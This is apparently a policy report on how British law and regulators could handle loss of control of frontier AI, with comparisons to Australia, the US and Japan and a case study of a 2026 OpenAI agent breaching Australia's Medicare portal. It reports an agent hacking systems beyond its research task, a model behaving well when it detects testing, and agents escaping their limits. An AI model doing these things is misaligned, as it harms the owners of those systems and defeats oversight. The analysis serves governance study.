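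Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, is mainly about misuse. It argues that governments need stronger justification to act before harm has occurred, to restrict companies that did not themselves cause the harm, or to bypass normal lawmaking. It also argues that restrictions would gain little time because freely downloadable models were only months behind the best ones. In August, according to the essay list in their *At a glance*, they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

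Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a milder sceptical position. It accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. This argument applies better to research budgets than to a rule whose costs would fall mostly on a few very rich companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not defend the current British arrangements either. They support transparency requirements for developers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which they think would help however AI turns out. They concede that governments have done little to build resilience, and warn that continued neglect may force them into harsher and less effective measures.

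### Where the sceptical case is weakest

The argument about slow adoption applies much better to hospitals, which have procedures to change and patients who might sue, than to AI companies. A frontier developer can use a new model for its own research the day the model finishes training, and AI already leads a fast-growing share of that work at Anthropic. The model then gets access to some of the most consequential systems it could reach, including the code that trains its successor, before any outside organisation has had a chance to find out whether it is reliable.

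Trying systems on small tasks first filters out clumsy ones like the paperclip robot. It is much less effective against a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in most of AISI's runs. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers can look inside their models, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that this does not yet show conclusively whether a model would behave the same way outside a test.

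Resilience is also less reassuring for loss of control than for misuse. Society learned to live with computer worms because each outbreak ended, and people could patch their machines before the next. A loss of control that is hard or impossible to reverse may not leave that opportunity. Better cybersecurity would still make an escape harder, so resilience is worth having even if Christiano is right. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends it on the less optimistic assumption that damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

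The essay *AI is not normal technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but it objects to the step from "AI's effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks none of their arguments is conclusive. He argues that the arguments show, at most, that progress will be slower and more uneven than people like Christiano expect.

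The remaining disagreement can be small in practice. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers disagreed about whether an explosion in AI research would lead to AI outdoing every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but they agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

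### Acting when the probability is disputed

Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on such probabilities because the estimates are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. Officials have to avoid giving a probability for much the same reason. This is a fair criticism of anyone who bases a calculation on a figure as precise as 7.3%. But officials still have to decide what to do, and leaving the law alone is also a decision. It can help to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a particular rule to be worth its cost.

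Call the probability of catastrophe *p*, the share of that probability which the rule removes *r*, the loss *L* and the cost of the rule *C*. The rule is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs Britain £2 billion over ten years, including enforcement, compliance and delayed products. Suppose also that it removes 2% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the country £10 trillion, roughly three years of national output. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, the expected benefit is *p* × £200 billion, so the rule breaks even when *p* is 1%.

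The table shows the expected benefit for a range of estimates, to set against the £2 billion cost.

| Probability of catastrophe over the ten years | Rule removes 0.2% of the risk | Rule removes 2% | Rule removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (about the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100) | £0.08bn | £0.8bn | £8bn |
| 5% (median researcher, extinction or disempowerment) | £1bn | £10bn | £100bn |
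| 10% (Christiano, takeover within a year) | £2bn | £20bn | £200bn |
| 50% (Christiano, takeover within three years at full speed) | £10bn | £100bn | £1,000bn |

If the rule removes 2% of the risk, only someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the risk should oppose it. If it removes 0.2%, the median researcher should oppose it too, and the rule only just breaks even at Christiano's estimate of 10%. An error in the share of risk removed (*r*) matters as much as an error in the size of the risk (*p*), yet people argue far more about *p*.

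The estimates in the table are less comparable than they look, because they cover different events and periods. For example, the superforecasters' 0.38% covers the years to 2100, which is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly.

The size of the loss can also change the answer. If everyone in Britain died, and the government valued 70 million lives at £2 million each, the loss would be £140 trillion. A rule that removed 2% of the risk would then break even at a probability of about 0.07%. The method starts to fail at this scale, because someone who counts all future generations can make *L* as large as they like, and then any probability above zero justifies any cost.

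The method also fails if nobody knows whether *r* is positive. A strict national rule might push development towards less careful companies or countries. If it raised the risk by 0.2%, the last row of the table would show an expected loss of £10 billion, so believing in a high probability does not justify a badly designed rule. *C* also leaves out an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. That objection is much stronger against a licence to train models than against a duty to report incidents.

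People who think catastrophe is more likely (a higher *p*) often expect a rule to remove a smaller share of the risk (a lower *r*). A sceptic might put the risk at 0.5% and expect a modest rule to remove a tenth of it, because ordinary precautions usually work. A pessimist might put the risk at 50% and expect the same rule to remove only a thousandth of it, because they believe nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Both expect the rule to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, so they could vote for the same bill. If the loss is £10 trillion, that reduction is worth £5 billion.

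This favours starting with rules that are cheap and produce information. If compulsory incident reporting cost £50 million and removed 0.1% of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 0.5%, without counting what officials would learn about *p* and *r* from the reports. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building governments' capacity to act before experts agree, because delay carries its own risks. A power to halt training costs relatively little until somebody uses it, but using it wrongly could cost a company billions. Officials could therefore create the power while the probability is still in dispute, but would need a much better estimate before deciding to use it.

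## What existing regulators can and cannot require of a frontier developer

British regulators can already demand documents, enter premises, fine companies and order them to stop an activity. If a regulator could use those powers on a frontier developer, Parliament might not need to create new ones. But Parliament gave each regulator its powers for a particular purpose, such as protecting personal data or keeping medical devices safe, and did not have loss of control in mind.

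### The white paper and the 2024 response

Britain chose its approach before ChatGPT came out. In July 2022 the government proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). It also asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". Losing control of an AI system looked like one of the most hypothetical risks in 2022, so this advice steered regulators away from it.

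The white paper of March 2023 gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- organisations should be transparent about how they use AI and able to explain its results
- systems should treat people fairly
- somebody should be accountable for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Companies have no legal duty to follow the UK's AI principles. The Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) says that regulators could at first apply them at their own discretion, and that a duty to have "due regard" to them might come later. That duty would have fallen on regulators, not companies. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the result "toothless exhortation". A regulator that thinks a developer is too secretive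 can cite the transparency principle, but it needs some other law to make the developer answer.

The government answered its critics in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It kept the principles non-statutory, gave regulators £10 million to build their skills, and promised to look for gaps in their powers. It also acknowledged that the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "face the least clear legal responsibilities", although their systems present some of the greatest potential risks. Such systems do not fit within any one regulator's remit, and many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train them.

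The department gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates against an applicant because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased data. The accountants would probably be liable under equality law, since it is hard to hold anyone but the final user liable. They have no way to fix the model, though they can stop using the tool.

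The department expected that every country would eventually want binding measures on the design, development and deployment of the most capable systems. It suggested choosing which developers to cover by combining a compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. But it would consider legislating only if

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
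- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk
- it had found a targeted measure that would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The Conservatives lost power five months later, so these conditions do not bind the present government. They are still a useful standard because ministers who were reluctant to legislate wrote them.

### Six regulators and an unreleased model

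The developer from the first section is testing a new model on its own engineering work months before release. Suppose it has its headquarters in California and a laboratory in London.

**The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)** enforces data protection law, which applies as early as training because developers train models on internet text that contains a lot of personal data. The ICO can demand information, audit a company, order it to stop processing data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, though enforcing it abroad can be slow. The ICO fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, and the two were still arguing about jurisdiction three years later.

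In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over whether it had properly assessed the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot. Snap redid the assessment and the ICO closed the case. But a developer that handles personal data lawfully has met its duties under data protection law even if the resulting model resists shutdown. A model used mainly to write code for its successor may process hardly any personal data. If the model broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would normally have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it, but the developer might not have to report anything.

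**Ofcom**, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service in Britain. These powers reach foreign companies, but they apply only to online services with British users, which a model in training or internal deployment is not. The Act also does not cover every released chatbot. At a hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that chatbots involving neither contact between users nor live search were outside the Act, and that the government was seeking a power to bring them in.

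The financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England, have strong powers over firms that need their permission to operate, but a developer does not need permission to sell a model to a bank. Since January 2025 the regulators have also had powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the regulators can set rules for it, investigate it and, in the end, bar it from serving financial firms. But these powers concern the services it supplies to those firms, and would not cover what a developer does with an unreleased model on its own computers.

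The regulators have been cautious about intervening even in banks' own use of AI. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised their "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Such tests would help with the machine-speed form of the passive route to losing control.

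**The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)** can act when a company has too much market power, merges with a rival or treats consumers unfairly. The 2024 government response notes that competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as businesses that deploy their models. Under a 2024 Act, the CMA can also make a company with "strategic market status" carry out a particular test and hand over the results. It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025, but left out its Gemini assistant for the time being.

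The CMA therefore comes closer than most regulators to being able to order a frontier developer to run a test, but the test would have to serve a competition purpose. Competition law might also discourage some precautions, because several developers that agreed to slow down together might have to convince the CMA that they were not running a cartel.

**The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA)** has some of the strongest powers, within a narrow field. Higher-risk medical devices need independent certification before anyone can sell them, and manufacturers must report serious incidents. The agency can have unsafe devices removed from the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. Foreign manufacturers must appoint a representative in Britain. These rules depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose for the product, so a general-purpose model with no intended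 medical purpose is not a medical device, even if people regularly ask it about their symptoms.

**The Health and Safety Executive (HSE)** enforces the broadest duty. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside the company to risks to their health or safety. The duty applies whatever the business makes and whether or not it has released anything. On a plain reading, a company that trained a dangerous model in London would owe this duty during training and internal deployment.

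A developer could breach health and safety law without anyone being hurt. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that a possible danger to the public was enough. HSE inspectors can enter premises, demand documents and immediately prohibit an activity that they think involves a risk of serious personal injury.

However, a developer could plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover loss of control. In 2008 the House of Lords said the Act is concerned with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones, and the developer could call experts who think loss of control is fanciful. No court appears to have considered whether the duty covers the behaviour of an AI model. HSE would also have trouble finding out about the model, because the reports employers must send it cover injuries, some diseases and listed events such as a crane collapse.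 And the Act mostly covers work in Great Britain, so lawyers could dispute whether it applied if engineers in London ran the training on computers in Texas.

The table shows how each body does on the test before a model's release, during training and internal deployment.

| Body | What triggers its powers | Do they reach training or internal deployment? | Enforceable duty | Right to information | Power to stop | Frontier expertise | Reach abroad |
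|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Use of personal data | Both, if personal data is involved | Data only | Data only | Data only | Limited | Yes, if the company serves people in Britain |
| Ofcom | An online service with British users | Neither | No | No | No | Limited | Only after release |
| FCA and Bank of England | Financial permission, or designation as a critical supplier | Neither, apart from services to financial firms | No | No | No | Limited | Designated suppliers only |
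| CMA | Market power, mergers or treatment of consumers | Both, for those purposes | Competition and consumer law only | Same | Same | Limited | Yes, if British markets are affected |
| MHRA | An intended medical purpose | Only for a medical device | Devices only | Devices only | Devices only | Limited | Yes, for devices sold in Britain |
| HSE | Danger to people from work in Great Britain | Arguably both | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |
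| AISI | The developer's consent | Both, by consent | No | No | No | Yes | By consent only |

None of these bodies passes alone. They could pass together, but their powers are hard to pool. In the leading case of *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use a statutory power to promote the purposes of the Act that created it. The same principle applies to regulators, so the ICO could not audit a developer's use of personal data as a pretext for finding out whether the model resists shutdown.

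The most promising combination is probably HSE and AISI. HSE could authorise its inspectors to bring AISI's experts with them. Together they might have a duty to enforce, a right to information, a power to stop the activity and the expertise to use that power well. But this would work only at a British laboratory, and only if someone alerted them and the courts accepted a new reading of a 1974 law.

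When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked which regulators could block an AI system because of risks that arose in its development, the main example the minister could think of was the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after release. He did not mention HSE. Medical device regulation is another example, but neither set of rules would apply to the developer's engineering model.

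### What AISI can do without legal powers

AISI is not a regulator, so it responds to a dangerous capability by discussing safeguards with the developer and working with the rest of government, according to the 2024 government response. It does not certify systems as safe, because the department doubted that existing techniques could justify doing so.

The developer can refuse AISI's advice. AISI can then tell ministers, but they have no ordinary power to order the developer to comply. When an emergency is happening or about to happen, however, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations that can ban specified activities. That might allow ministers to have a British data centre switched off, but they would have to be satisfied that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations could not bind a data centre in another country.

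Voluntary cooperation has worked better than might be expected of an arrangement without legal force. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that AISI moved as quickly as a start-up. Developers get skilled testing and some credit for agreeing to it. They pledged early access at the 2023 summit, but within months there were reports that AISI could not get some models before release. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs were worried about this. Companies can also change their minds, as the reports about OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 suggested.

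AISI might lose some of this goodwill if it were given the powers of a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar worry, that regulating companies would make it harder for AISI to do research with them. Engineers may well talk more freely to a visiting researcher than to an inspector who can fine their employer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow, because its work also keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese development.

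AISI could get a legal right of access without becoming a regulator. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch does not license or fine airlines, yet its inspectors can legally demand evidence after a crash. A similar right would let AISI require information from developers while leaving fines and bans to another body. It might still make companies more guarded, so the concern about losing their goodwill would be weaker but would remain.

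### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials. On 10 November, four weeks after the inquiry opened, it agreed to publish its report, *Guardrails for growth*, which came out on 18 November.

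People who leave a company over safety are not a random sample of its staff, and company representatives have an obvious interest too. Their possible bias matters less for most of the ten gaps, because anyone can check whether a legal power exists. How badly Britain needs the power is more a matter of judgement. The table lists each gap with a question from the test and the closest provision in existing law.

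| Gap the committee found | Question in the test | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Duty | HSE's "reasonably practicable" standard, which sets no threshold for AI |
| No statutory power to access models | Information | The CMA's power to order tests, for competition purposes |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Information, expertise | The FCA's power to commission outside reviews of financial firms |
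| Too few controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Duty, stopping | HSE's prohibition notices, if a court accepted their use |
| No safety evidence required before release | Duty, information | Certification of medical devices |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Information | Reports of personal data breaches and device failures |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stopping | Court orders blocking services that break the Online Safety Act |
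| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Stopping | Nothing close |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Outside the test | Negligence and data protection claims |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Information | Employment law, which protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety |

British law contains a version of almost every power on the committee's list, but usually for a different danger. The exception is irreversible release, where a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can copy and run it. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that these models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. A regulator can have faulty heart monitors recalled because the manufacturer knows roughly where they went, but nobody keeps a list of everyone who has copied a model.

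The lack of compulsory incident reporting may be the easiest gap to close. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister what reporting requirements applied when AI agents escaped their limits, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Existing powers appear to require a developer to report an escape only if it also involves something else, such as personal data or an injury.

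The committee makes recommendations on each gap and suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

For loss of control, the duty to prevent harm would matter most, because it would apply to the developer even if the model had no users. Targeted laws could give regulators the powers they lack over information and deployment. Criminal offences for misuse would help much less, since usually nobody has told the system to escape. Digital rights would mainly help people after harm had occurred. An international convention could help with companies based abroad, and the committee has asked for evidence on how Britain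 might secure one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

Most of the 2024 conditions for legislation now look satisfied. AISI's directors have told the prime minister that existing safeguards have significant limitations. Two leading companies have reportedly considered withholding their models, so it is hard to be confident that every company will keep its voluntary commitments. Regulators' existing powers do little before a model is released. It remains doubtful whether a targeted measure could significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation. That condition is the hardest to satisfy, particularly for a country where few leading developers have their headquarters.

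The government has not committed itself. In a letter of 23 September, the minister told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI Bill nine days earlier, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for a response passed without any commitments. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027.

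### The case for leaving AI to the sectors

A good argument for regulating AI by sector is that the harm most AI systems can do depends on where people use them. A program that ranks films and one that ranks patients for surgery may use nearly the same mathematics, but a regulator that understands surgery will ask better questions about the second. An AI regulator would have to learn about surgery, lending, broadcasting and every other sector, or consult the people who already know them.

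The minister defended the approach in February 2026, arguing that governments regulate better when they can name the particular harm they are worried about. When a peer compared AI to medicines, which need approval before sale, he said that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He considered AISI's testing before release and enforcement afterwards an appropriate starting position. The comparison with the internet works for AI as a whole, because nobody could approve every use in advance, but it works less well for a handful of frontier models, since each comes from an identifiable company that decides when to release it.

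Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), they wanted stronger coordination between regulators and did not want a single super-regulator. Regulators tend to favour giving the job to bodies like their own, but they also have direct experience of the work.

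The three regulators confirmed that their powers apply where someone deploys or uses an AI system, and that none of them can refuse or approve a new AI product. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, said regulation could not keep pace with AI development. This weakens one of the main claims for sector-based regulation, that it is flexible. A regulator can rewrite its guidance in a few months as people find new uses for AI, but it cannot give itself authority over companies or activities that Parliament left out.

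Another advantage of relying on existing regulators is that it can avoid duplicate rules. A bank that uses AI to assess loans already has to satisfy the FCA on lending, the ICO on data and the EHRC on discrimination, and it might reasonably object to a fourth regulator examining the same decision. But as Ritchie and colleagues note, the government admitted in its 2021 AI strategy that having many regulators can itself produce duplicate or contradictory rules. And new rules for an unreleased model on the developer's own computers would not duplicate existing ones, because no sector regulator covers such a model.

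A lack of resources is a more immediate problem for the regulators. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that the EHRC's greatest hurdle was money. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounts to a 35% cut. The £10 million that the government announced in 2024 would come to less than £800,000 each if the 13 or so regulators that deal with AI shared it equally, whereas AISI started with £100 million.

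Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee in 2024, thought it was "right to work through existing regulators" but worried that they had too little money compared with the developers. Computer Weekly also quotes him saying that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed.

The regulators told the 2026 hearing that they mostly had the powers they needed but lacked the money. They were talking about discrimination and other harms to people's rights, and they may be right about those. For loss of control, they lack powers more than money. A bigger budget would help the ICO hire people who understand frontier models, but it would not give it the power to halt a training run that used personal data lawfully.

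Regulators may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government replaced the head of the CMA in January 2025 after deciding that its plans to promote growth were insufficient. Another regulator might therefore be reluctant to try an untested power on an industry the government favours, although this does not show that the CMA has been lenient with AI companies.

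The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in 2024 that existing regulators would struggle to "reach" the relevant companies, and that smaller businesses could carry too much of the burden as a result. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in its September 2026 report and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It wants a dedicated regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for others. Its evidence was about uses such as profiling prisoners and scanning faces in public, which sector regulators should be best at handling, so its criticism is a problem for the system's defenders. That focus also means the regulator it proposes might spend most of its time on harms that have little to do with loss of control.

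The 2024 government response defended regulation by context "for the large majority of AI systems" but made an exception for the most capable ones. It evidently treated leaving a hospital's scheduling software to health regulators as compatible with placing duties directly on the developers of frontier models. Britain has already done something similar for one harm. The minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that model developers would face distinct criminal liability over their models' ability to create child sexual abuse material.

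### Australia, the United States and Japan

These three countries also have light-touch frameworks, which rely on existing law, guidance and voluntary commitments instead of new binding duties on frontier developers. Most of their answers to the test resemble Britain's, but each country differs in an important way.

In 2024 the Australian government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would also have covered general-purpose models. The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. These would have been the main duty on developers, but the government dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 in favour of existing law and a new AI safety institute.

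Australia has stronger powers to respond once an incident has occurred. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can, as a last resort, direct the owner of a critical asset to act, or to stop acting, during a serious incident. Some data centres count as critical assets. If an escaped AI system were running in one of them, the government might be able to order the owner to shut it down without having to establish who had trained it. It could not give this order to a data centre in another country. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create some comparable powers to issue directions.

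The United States is in a different position on jurisdiction because most of the leading developers outside China are American, so the federal government could bind them directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models more advanced than any then available to report their training runs and safety tests, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial production for national defence, and critics thought this stretched the Act too far. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

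While it was in force, the order gave the government a right to information at the training stage, which Britain has never had, but no power to halt the training. A president could try to restore it without Congress, though the next president could quickly revoke it again.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer and competition regulator, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their investors about their partnerships. It can also act against companies that deceive consumers. Many developers publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and the commission might have a case against a developer that misled its customers about following one. This would make some voluntary promises partly enforceable,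 but a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less. Federal testing of frontier models depends on the companies' agreement, much as AISI's does.

Japan, unlike Britain, has a law that specifically addresses AI developers, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. It covers research and development as well as use, so it applies while a model is still being trained. The Act tells businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, and it provides for the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance. But it contains no penalties, and it gives officials no power to stop a developer's work or make it follow the guidance. A developer that ignored the guidance might lose goodwill and perhaps government contracts.

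## How existing law handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training broke into a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer was American and had not released the model, so this was close to the kind of case where sector regulators have the fewest powers. Several similar incidents came to light over the next four months. None did much harm, but they are the best available evidence of how soon authorities learn that an agent has exceeded its limits and what they can then do.

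### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

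Medicare manages the data of more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026). But OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems.

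Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
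| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach at the United Nations | 96 |
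| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and mandatory rules | 144 |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and text messages | 157 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The size of that review may explain much of the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by then, but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia for another 23 days.

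An email describing a "security vulnerability" arrived at 2.42am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it until a routine check almost 36 hours later. Services Australia then treated it roughly like any other vulnerability report. It checked the problem, started fixing it and told its own technology executives. The agency handled the portal competently, but the news that a frontier developer's agent had broken into a government system took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI.

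The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but not for an incident that officials were unsure how to classify.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a law requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut only 26 of the 92 days. Shortening the first 54 days would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely while they worked.

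### Australia's response

Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Within two days the government was considering compulsory reporting under AI laws planned for 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

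OpenAI cooperated once the breach was public. It set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In early October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The committee could not have forced him to come from abroad.

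On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Eleven months earlier, the government had dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails. Until parliament passes the new laws, the government would have much the same legal powers to respond to an identical breach as it had in June.

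### Which Australian law applied

Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, and the offence can cover someone abroad if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia. But prosecutors have to show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and there is no public evidence that any of them meant the agent to break in.

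Prosecutors could not easily rely on the agent's own behaviour either. Australian criminal law attributes to a company what its employees, agents and officers do, but an "agent" in that sense is almost certainly a legal person with authority to act for the company, which an AI agent is not. A company can also be at fault if its culture tolerated or encouraged an offence. That would help prosecutors prove the company's intent, but they would still need somebody whose act they could attribute to the company.

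The case would be stronger for a later breach, because by 21 July OpenAI knew that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems and could no longer claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes outside researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents may still have been attacking websites in September. However, foreseeing a risk is not the same as intending the result.

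Some experts wanted a prosecution anyway (Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026)). In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The review suggested making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first for AI, though Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. The new offence would largely remove the problem of intent, since the case would depend on what precautions OpenAI had taken.

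Privacy law was less useful. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks* says that a person affected by this kind of breach might sue the AI provider for a serious invasion of privacy. If the agent took no personal information, nobody could bring that claim. Australian law also requires organisations to notify people of serious breaches of their personal data, but that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the breach.

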